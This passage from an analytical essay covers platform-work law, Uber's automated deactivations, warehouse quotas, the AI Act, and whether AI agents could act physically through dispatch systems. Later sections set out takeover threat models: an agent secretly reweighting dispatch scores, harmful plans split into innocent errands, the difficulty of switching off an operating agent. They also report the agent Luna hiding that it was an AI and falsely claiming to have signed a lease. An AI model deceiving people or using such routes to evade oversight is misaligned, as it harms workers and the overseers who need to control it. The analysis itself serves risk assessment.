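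On December 2 the European Commission, which enforces EU law, urged the member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Brussels Times' account of the statement includes no threat of legal action. The Commission may not have reached that stage yet. In July 2026 it sent warning letters over several directives that countries should have written into national law in May, and gave them two months to respond, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crackdown intensifies as member states face legal action*. On a similar schedule, letters about platform work would go out in early 2027. A country that still fails to act can be taken to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a whistle-blower directive.

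Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

Workers in the late countries have some protection. Spain and Belgium already presumed that at least some platform workers were employees, and the GDPR has applied across the EU since 2018. But a late country may have to fix its existing law before the new duties can work. In January 2026, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area run purely through an app could not have its own works council, the elected body through which German employees are consulted. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* quotes a colleague who explains that digital control through an app does not replace the organizational leadership that the law requires. The riders therefore lacked the usual body for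 discussing the software, partly because they no longer had a local manager.

### Uber's human reviewers in court

The GDPR restricts the use of software alone to make decisions that seriously affect someone. A company can therefore defend itself by showing that a person took part in the decision, and the courts have had to decide how much that person must do.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. The drivers received a notice and had no personal contact with anyone, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which summarizes one of the rulings. Uber said that employees on a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The first court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as fully automated, according to Turner (2023), a barrister.

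The court issued two other judgments that day, one on Uber and one on its rival Ola, that dealt more directly with dispatch. In the other Uber case, drivers had asked for information about batched matching and upfront pricing (WageIndicator), while the Ola drivers wanted to know about their fraud scores and how the company allocated journeys. The court largely granted the requests in all three cases, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings. It also refused to let the companies cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain a decision (Eurofound). Wolt later asked Estonia for much the same trade-secret exception.

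The appeal court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind its decisions and their relative weight. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to obey the order in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU, the union that supported them.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, over automated deactivations. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

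Uber disputes the Dutch regulator's finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that the fine was disproportionate because so few drivers were affected (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The 126 drivers it cited were only those deactivated for low ratings in a single year, which excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The finding covers conduct between 2018 and 2022, not how Uber reviews accounts now. Uber has appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

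The reviewers in the Amsterdam case did too little for their work to count as human review, and in the later case the regulator found no reviewers. We can't judge the quality of the average review from these two cases, because courts and regulators hear only the disputes brought to them. But the cases do show that a company's assurance about human review needs checking.

A human review can also be worthless even when the company describes it truthfully. Suppose software flags 150 accounts a day for fraud, and 45 of them belong to innocent drivers. One reviewer spends her whole working day on them, with three minutes for each, and sees only the software's summary. If she approves 145 of the closures, at least 40 of the 45 innocent drivers still lose their accounts. A person made every decision, but the review changed almost nothing. A regulator could check for this by looking at how often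 reviewers reverse the software and how often drivers later win their appeals.

Human Rights Watch's survey of platform workers in Texas suggests that mistaken deactivations may be common. Nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, Simet and Bacciarelli write. These figures are self-reported, but if they are even roughly right, it seems unlikely that platforms check cases carefully before deactivating workers.

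The directive is stricter than the GDPR here because it requires a human to take the decision, but it doesn't specify how long that person must spend on it or what they must review. It requires training and authority for the staff who oversee the system and answer workers' questions, but doesn't expressly require them for the person who closes an account. National courts will probably have to decide whether a click is enough to count as a human decision, and the Amsterdam ruling gives them a reason to say that it isn't.

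### Penalties for ratings, monitoring and quotas

Dispatch software can punish workers without closing their accounts. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they had missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. These riders kept their accounts but had a worse choice of hours than other riders, so a rule that covered only dismissals would not have protected them.

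In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million and ordered it to make changes. This was partly because the company had not done enough to ensure that its rating system was accurate and fair, or to let riders contest its decisions. The authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024, after an investigation that began with the death of a young rider in a crash in Florence. After he died, Glovo's system had sent him a message saying that it had deactivated his account.

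In 2026 a Milan court placed the Italian arms of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The earlier fines had evidently not resolved the wider dispute about how these companies treat riders, though the supervision concerned exploitation in general and not only software.

Warehouse workers have had to rely on other laws. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million for excessive monitoring. Amazon's scanners recorded interruptions as short as one minute and flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The regulator accepted that Amazon needed live data to run a warehouse and help workers who were having trouble, but objected to how precise the measurements were and to Amazon keeping them for 31 days. Amazon disputed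 the findings and appealed. The decision limited what the company could record about workers but did not stop it from using software to assign them items.

California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, comes closer to regulating the pace of work. Large warehouse employers must give each worker a written description of any quota she must meet, and they can't enforce a quota that prevents her from taking breaks or using the bathroom. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to provide these descriptions at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Amazon appealed and said it didn't use fixed quotas but compared workers with their peers.

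Comparing workers with their peers makes it difficult to give written notice of a quota. The weekly cut-off changes with everyone's speed, so a picker can't know on Monday how many items she will need to have picked by Friday to meet it. The Labor Commissioner considered this the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. The penalty of $100 per violation is small for Amazon, but a rule against hidden quotas would have little effect if a company could avoid it by using a quota that keeps changing.

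### Newer rules on AI

The EU's AI Act also applies to employers that aren't platforms. It classes AI as high-risk when an employer uses it to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", to monitor performance, or to help decide on promotion or dismissal. Employers will have to assign trained people to oversee such systems and tell workers that the systems are in use. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

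The wording makes it debatable which dispatch programs the rule covers. A program that sends the nearest free car uses the driver's location, which is not really a personal trait. If a program uses a courier's past refusals to predict whether she will accept an order, it is using her individual behaviour, so it seems to fall within the rule. Most real systems combine the two methods. The oversight requirement applies to the system as a whole, so nobody has to approve each delivery.

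California adopted a law in September 2026 that addresses dismissals decided by AI alone. An employer could argue that the AI did not act alone because a manager approved its recommendation, a defence that failed in Amsterdam. The effect of such a law will depend on what a manager has to do for a court to accept that the manager made the decision.

### What the law requires of the customer

All these laws bind the company that runs the system or employs the workers. The customer appears in the Platform Work Directive mainly as the "recipient of the service", who requests the work and may rate the person who does it. The directive gives this recipient no duties and doesn't require it to be human. The preamble allows for the recipient to be the platform itself or another company in the same group.

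If an AI agent uses a shop's account to send a courier across Milan with a sealed parcel, the platform must already have told the courier how it assigns jobs. If she refuses the job and the platform wants to suspend her for it, a human must make that decision. But none of these duties requires anyone to ask why the agent is sending the parcel, or to tell the courier that software placed the order. The shop remains responsible under ordinary contract and criminal law for what it does through its account, just as if an employee had placed the order. None of the laws above requires DoorDash's video call with new merchants, which is a company policy.

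Disclosure would do little to protect workers from fraudulent customers. A full explanation of Uber's matching system would not have told Lo-Letha Hall about the phone calls to William Brock. The directive's most relevant provision, in its article on safety, requires platforms to take preventive measures against violence and harassment and to provide effective channels for reporting them. A court might read this as a duty to screen suspicious orders, at least where a platform already knows about a type of fraud, but that duty would again protect only employees.

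Requiring a human to make decisions about accounts could also help protect workers from false ratings. A hostile customer, or a program with many accounts, might give a driver a string of false low ratings. If software automatically closes accounts that fall below a certain score, the attacker can in effect fire her. A human reviewer might notice that the ratings all came from new accounts on the same evening. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they took rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Workers might find it easier to refuse if they believed that a person would listen to their reasons.

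It is less clear whether the directive would cover a marketplace such as RentAHuman. The preamble excludes sites that merely advertise requests or display available workers, and RentAHuman's requesters usually choose from the people who apply. But the site also holds payments in escrow, and processing payments can be part of a platform's role, along with matching people with work. If RentAHuman's role in matching were large enough and it used automated systems to manage workers in the EU, it would have the duties of a platform, while the AI agents that hire people there would still be customers.

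A company that let an AI agent run its dispatch system would keep all its duties under the directive. The definition covers any electronic system that makes or supports significant decisions about workers, whether the program solves an assignment problem or reasons in plain language. The company would still need a person to close a worker's account.

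## How a dispatch system differs from an autonomous AI agent

An AI agent called Luna manages a gift shop in San Francisco and its staff. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how much AI systems can do unsupervised, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna's instructions were to open a store and make a profit. Luna then chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

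Uber's matching program can find the best of millions of pairings between drivers and riders, but it will never conclude that a street needs a gift shop. Luna chooses its own steps, which makes it an autonomous agent, and the shop, Andon Market, gives us something to compare with the earlier cases:

| | Ride-hailing and delivery apps | Amazon's warehouse software | RentAHuman | Luna at Andon Market |
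|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The company | Amazon | The requester, human or AI | Andon Labs |
| Possible tasks | Trips and deliveries | Handling goods in the building | Anything somebody agrees to do | Shop work, plus whatever contractors sell |
| Why workers comply | Pay per job, and fear of fewer offers | Wages, and fear of warnings | A one-off payment, or curiosity | Guaranteed wages from Andon Labs |
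| What workers know | Addresses, pay, sometimes the goods | The item and where it goes | Whatever the requester writes | The task, the shop, and that the manager is an AI |
| Who pays | The company, out of customers' payments | Amazon | The requester, through escrow | Andon Labs |
| Check of completion | Scans, photographs, phone location | Scans | Photographs, videos or other proof | Security cameras, and photographs on request |
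| Who can refuse or override | Workers can decline offers | Managers can override staffing, while workers can only stop or quit | Workers can ignore a listing | Staff can object, and Andon Labs has the last word |
| Planning across tasks | Combines trips to save time | Coordinates goods and staff in one building | None by the site, though an agent using it may plan | Plans the whole business |
| Changing its own limits | Adjusts some weights toward targets that staff set | Follows formulas that Amazon chose | None | Writes shop policies, but can't change the lease or the employment contracts |

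People set the goal in every column except sometimes RentAHuman's, but the dispatch programs' goals leave much less open. Once a program has the predicted pickup times, minimizing the total wait is a calculation with a right answer. Luna, which was instructed to make a profit, had to decide for itself whether to sell candles. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site bzh.life, and the shop had lost about $13,000 by then.

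An agent's limits are also looser. Meituan's program can raise the weight on punctuality during the day, but it can't get a bigger budget. Luna applied for a loan, according to the same report. It isn't sinister for a shop manager to ask for credit, but it means an agent can try to increase a fixed budget by ordinary means.

Luna had more freedom than Amazon's software but was not a stricter boss. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier, and it only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs' staff eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision. A simple program that counted late arrivals would have flagged the problem in the first few weeks.

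Andon Labs designed this experiment and is the main source on how it went. The company expects AI to take over management, so it has some interest in showing that Luna can do the job, although it has been fairly open about the mistakes.

### Operating a dispatch system, or ordering through it

An agent that orders through a dispatch system is a customer with an account, which chooses from the services the company sells and pays for each one. The company's program still assigns the work to people and sets the terms. An agent that operates the system would set its objective function and every worker's deadlines, pay and penalties.

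Suppose the managers of a concert hall want 300 taxis outside when a show ends at 11 p.m. An agent acting as a customer has to request 300 rides, and a fraud check may well stop them. An agent operating the system could add a bonus to the program's score for every trip that ends near the hall after 10:30, without creating any orders. If a driver could take either a trip that scores 15 and goes to the suburbs or one that scores 14 and ends near the hall, a bonus of 2 raises the second trip's score to 16, and the program offers her that one. She sees an ordinary passenger and destination. By 11, real trips have brought far more taxis than usual to the area around the hall.

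This distinction matters for the commenter's scenario in the first section, of a rogue AI taking control of an Amazon warehouse and shipping any product to any address. Anyone with an Amazon account and a credit card can already do most of that. An AI that controlled the warehouse could also get the goods for free and perhaps hide the orders, until somebody at Amazon noticed that the stock and the payments didn't match.

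Luna is an operator on a tiny scale and also a customer. It sets its staff's schedules and sends them tasks through Slack, a workplace messaging app. It found painters through Yelp, a review site for local businesses, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. Uber, DoorDash, Meituan and Amazon have delegated many individual choices to software, but their staff still choose the objectives, and none of the accounts of their systems describes an agent in charge. An agent would have to break in or persuade the company to install it to become the operator of a system like theirs. Becoming a customer is much easier, especially with an account a person has already opened.

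### Refitting a small shop through separate errands

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to turn a closed stationery shop into a secondhand bookshop. She gives it a budget and a card, and the agent divides the work into nine errands:

| Errand | Who could do it | What it still needs | What that person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the lease | The woman herself | Somebody the landlord can hold to it | The whole plan |
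| Fetch the keys | A driver from a ride-hailing app | The landlord's agreement to hand them over | Two addresses and a sealed envelope |
| Measure and photograph the rooms | A worker from RentAHuman | An eye for damp walls and rotten floors | An empty shop and a list of measurements |
| Clear the old fittings | A removal crew | A decision about what belongs to the landlord, and perhaps a permit for a dumpster | An old shop on its way out |
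| Move sockets and lights | An electrician | A license in many places | The layout of the new shop |
| Paint the walls | A painter | Skill, and somebody to approve the result | The rooms and the colors |
| Deliver the shelves | The furniture store's drivers | Somebody to unlock the door | An address and some heavy boxes |
| Put up the shelves | A handyman | Judgment about whether the wall will hold them | A bookshop, nearly finished |
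| Deliver the first books | Warehouse workers and a courier | Somebody to sign for them | Single titles, then a box |

Existing dispatch systems would carry out the three deliveries with little conversation. RentAHuman might supply someone to measure the rooms, if anyone applied for the job. The removal crew, electrician, painter and handyman would come from ordinary contractors, who usually want to talk to the customer and perhaps see the place before quoting a price. A person or company has to be legally responsible for the lease, because a landlord will want someone to sue if the rent isn't paid. Andon Labs' own lease comes to $270,000 over three years.

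The errands also depend on each other. If the painter comes before the electrician, somebody will have to cut holes in a freshly painted wall. A dispatch program that sends a van with the shelves has no record of the wet paint, so the agent must keep track of the order itself and rearrange everything when one job runs late. Suppose each errand has a 90 percent chance of going right, independently of the others. The chance that all nine do is

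$$0.9^9\approx 0.39.$$

If the agent catches and repairs half of the failures, each errand succeeds 95 percent of the time and the whole plan's chance of success rises to about 63 percent. Much of an agent's usefulness therefore comes from noticing and fixing mistakes. A long plan can still be hard to complete even when each errand is easy.

Luna's results were similar. The mural was finished, but Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while going through a contractor site's list of countries, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, though the law required a human notary. Andon Labs obtained the permits.

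Workers who can see what a task is for can correct the agent's plan. At a Stockholm café that Andon Labs set up with another agent, Mona, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove (Willison, 2026). When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas recognized the problem because they worked in the kitchen, but the courier who brought the eggs could not have known anything was wrong with the order.

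Workers who know what their work is for could also object to a harmful plan. An agent can easily hide its purpose from a courier, who needs only a sealed box and an address. Hiding it from an electrician is harder, because he spends a day in the building and has to know what the power is for. Timothy B. Lee's argument that workers would realize what they were building is therefore stronger for construction than for transport. An agent could make up a cover story for the electrician, but the appeal of dispatch was that nobody had to deceive the courier.

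### The argument that dispatch defeats the objection

Someone who thinks that dispatch systems answer the objection that AI can't act physically could put the case like this:

1. Software without a body already directs the physical work of millions of people.
2. Most of these people do the work without knowing who wanted it or why.
3. An AI agent can enter tasks into the same systems, or hire people directly.
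4. An agent could divide a very harmful plan into tasks that such workers would accept.
5. Nobody would notice the plan and stop it in time.
6. Therefore an AI could do very great harm without a body.

The first premise is true and is enough on its own to refute the weak form of the objection. The second is true of couriers and pickers doing ordinary tasks, although drivers and managers often refuse or override the software when their pay or work is at stake. The third is true for an agent that acts as a customer, at least when a person or company supplies the account, but it is mostly hypothetical for an agent that operates a large system.

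The cases offer very little evidence for the fourth and fifth premises, which the argument needs to answer the strong form of the objection. Fraudsters split thefts into a few innocent errands and often got away with it, but the Moscow taxi jam was so visible that it ended the same day. Neither case shows whether a plan to do war-scale damage could consist of airport runs and deliveries of sealed parcels.

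The plans that the two camps imagine also make little use of dispatch. An AI would have to recruit Yudkowsky's laboratory assistants individually, and Lee's factory workers would have to stay for years. Uber is good at supplying large numbers of people for about twenty minutes each, which would help with either plan only when things need to be moved around.

Someone who accepts all this might still think AI deserves less credit than the argument implies, even for ordinary tasks. There are four replies of this kind, and each is right about only some agents.

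### Whether workers trust the software or the company

On one view, dispatch systems show only that people obey employers and large companies, not that they trust algorithms. A driver accepts a trip from Uber because she expects the company to pay her on time, as it has before. She would probably ignore the same offer from an unknown program.

RentAHuman, where workers take tasks from strangers and can't count on payment, gives this reply some support, and so does Andon Market. Luna's employees follow an AI's instructions, but Andon Labs formally employs them, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection, according to Fortune (2026). The company says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. We can't tell from this arrangement whether the staff would work for Luna if only Luna promised to pay them. We can't tell from the Alibaba pickers who worked faster for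 a machine either, because they all worked for Alibaba.

A customer on a dispatch platform doesn't need the worker's trust, because the worker trusts the platform. Lo-Letha Hall, an Uber driver, trusted Uber, which had accepted an order from a scammer. An AI agent with an account on such a platform benefits from the company's reputation in the same way. It could also avoid mentioning that it is an AI. Luna, an AI agent, did not always tell job applicants what it was. When one applicant politely remarked that Luna's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

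So the reply is fairly strong against an agent that tries to recruit people in its own name, but weak against one that places orders through a company people know. But people's trust in the company only covers the usual kind of job. A driver who collects a parcel because the app offered it would have good reason to stop and ask if the app told her to cut through a fence.

### How much a narrow menu allows

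Most dispatch systems offer a fixed set of services, and an AI agent that orders through them can't add new kinds of tasks. Uber, for example, sells rides and deliveries, and its app has no field for asking a driver to do other work, such as welding.

An AI agent that hires people gains the abilities of those who accept its offer, but only for the task they have agreed to do and for as long as they are willing to do it. Hiring somebody to carry a lamp, for example, doesn't give the agent an electrician's skill. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes too far when it argues that by hiring humans, an agent gains every physical capability that a human has, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with people face to face.

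But a narrow task can still be the one step an agent can't do itself. An agent that can do everything in a plan except fetch a package needs only a courier. Mehta and Deshkumar compare human-task marketplaces to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Solving one takes a few seconds and no special skill, and it can let a program into a site it couldn't otherwise enter. They also point out that security experts have usually assumed an attacker must find accomplices through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, all of which are slow. A marketplace with an API removes much of that delay.

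The agent must still combine separate services itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, found no general protocol for recruiting, paying, prioritizing and verifying arbitrary human work across institutions. Agents mostly turn to people when they get stuck, for example to approve an irreversible action or supply a password. In the shop example, the agent would have to use a ride-hailing app, a furniture store, a bookseller, RentAHuman and four contractors, each with its own way of booking, paying and proving that the work was done. This is tedious for a human and apparently still error-prone for an agent. Better software tends to remove such obstacles, but it would not resolve a missing license or an electrician's refusal to do the work.

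### What payments and logs reveal

Each errand leaves records that the police can request from the platform, as they did from Uber in one of the Florida fraud cases. An agent working through such platforms would leave much more evidence than a person who paid a neighbor in cash.

The records show whose account placed the order, but the account holder may not be the person responsible. The account that sent Hall to Brock's house had not led investigators to the scammers by the time of Brock's trial. If an agent is involved, the records lead to the account holder, who may say that the agent did it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a chain in which a user gives a task to an agent, which divides it among workers, so that each of them bears only a little of the responsibility. Records also help mainly after the event, when a package has already arrived.

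How much protection they offer depends a great deal on the size of the plan. Let $q$ be the chance that any one task leads somebody to investigate. If the tasks are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tasks does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, a plan of ten tasks has about a 1 percent chance of attracting an investigation. The chance rises to 63 percent for a thousand tasks and above 99.9 percent for ten thousand. This calculation assumes that tasks are independent, but investigators who look into one suspicious order can find the others on the same account, which makes large plans riskier still. Although an investigation may lead nowhere, the calculation helps explain why Lee, who imagines an army, expects the authorities to have plenty of warning, while those who imagine a handful of unwitting helpers don't.

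### Cutting off access

Yandex changed its software after the taxi jam, and Uber banned the account behind the false order. Andon Labs could cancel Luna's card at any time. People built these systems and can shut an agent out of them, so an agent might suddenly lose access to every worker it can reach.

Somebody has to notice the problem first. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asking "the Board" when it gets stuck. The people at Andon Labs monitor the shop more closely than almost any owner would, but the attendance problem, a harmless lapse by an agent that wasn't hiding anything, still lasted for months before they stepped in. An agent that a company had shut out could also try again with another account.

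An agent that operates the dispatch system is much harder to cut off than one that uses it as a customer. A platform loses almost nothing by banning one customer, but if an agent assigned Meituan's 60 million daily orders and the company switched it off at noon, many people would not get their lunch orders. Managers could still switch it off, but they would be tempted to wait and see whether the problem was real. Keeping the previous program ready to take over would make the decision easier. DoorDash once ran its old and new programs side by side on the same orders, and a company that always did this could disconnect an agent and lose only some efficiency.

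### What RAND's extinction scenarios require

RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate, but not whether it would try. Lead author Michael Vermeer summarizes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

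The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It could not rule out extinction from disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in communities that had isolated themselves, and the AI would then have to reach them. The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the planet too hot for anyone to live on, but the team found it unclear how an AI would bring this about.

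Physical action is a bottleneck in these scenarios. An AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to handle and spread a pathogen, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Of the four abilities that RAND considers necessary, dispatch helps most with getting people to take part without knowing what they are doing, since couriers don't need to be persuaded to carry a box. Dispatch is much less useful for making gases. Raw materials weighing 300 megatons would fill 12 million trucks carrying 25 tonnes each. The chemical plants would also need skilled staff, and Vermeer notes that they would have to escape international monitoring.

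Dispatch does not help an AI with the last of the four, continuing to operate once humans are gone. An AI that acts through drivers and pickers needs them alive, healthy and willing to come to work, as Amazon found when many of its workers stayed home in 2020.

Extinction is a very demanding standard, however. Conquerors have usually taken control of countries while leaving most of the inhabitants alive, and an AI seeking power would have good reason to keep its couriers alive. RAND's conclusions are less informative about this kind of takeover.

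### Gradual disempowerment

All the arguments so far are based on the assumption that an AI wants something and looks for people to carry it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without an AI planning it. Companies and governments would hand over one function after another because AI did each better or more cheaply, until people had little influence left.

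The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human needs today. People keep it that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need human labor and thought to function, which limits how badly they can treat people for long. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor make up about 60 percent of the economy, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI replaced most of that labor, people would lose their wages, then much of their power as customers, and eventually their leverage over a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Because the systems affect one another, losing influence over one would make it harder to keep influence over the others. The paper argues that people could end up unable to meet even basic needs.

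Dispatch software fits the beginning of this story. It has replaced the taxi dispatcher's thinking and left the driving to people. The paper mentions logistics among the areas where people have already delegated some choices to algorithms, and predicts that companies with strict human oversight will lose out to companies that give AI more authority. Amazon's plans to limit managers' overrides suggest how that competitive pressure works, because the aim was to save money and nobody at Amazon had to want less human control for its own sake.

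Kulveit and colleagues also expect that where existing incentives are already bad for people, AI will pursue them more effectively. China's delivery apps did this to some extent without an autonomous agent, by setting deadlines that riders broke traffic laws to meet.

Workers directed by dispatch software still have leverage, as is evident from 2020, when Amazon had to offer better terms to get its warehouses running again. They will keep that leverage as long as the software depends on them for physical work. If robots took over the lifting and driving, workers would lose it, and a company that had already automated all the decisions would have little left for people to do.

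Researchers disagree about whether that will happen soon. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they explicitly or implicitly assume AI will keep improving without interruption. The most important part of that assumption here is continued progress in robotics. Lee expects AI to need humans for decades, which Ajeya Cotra doubts. If Lee is right, a large part of the workforce could spend whole careers taking instructions from software that needs them.
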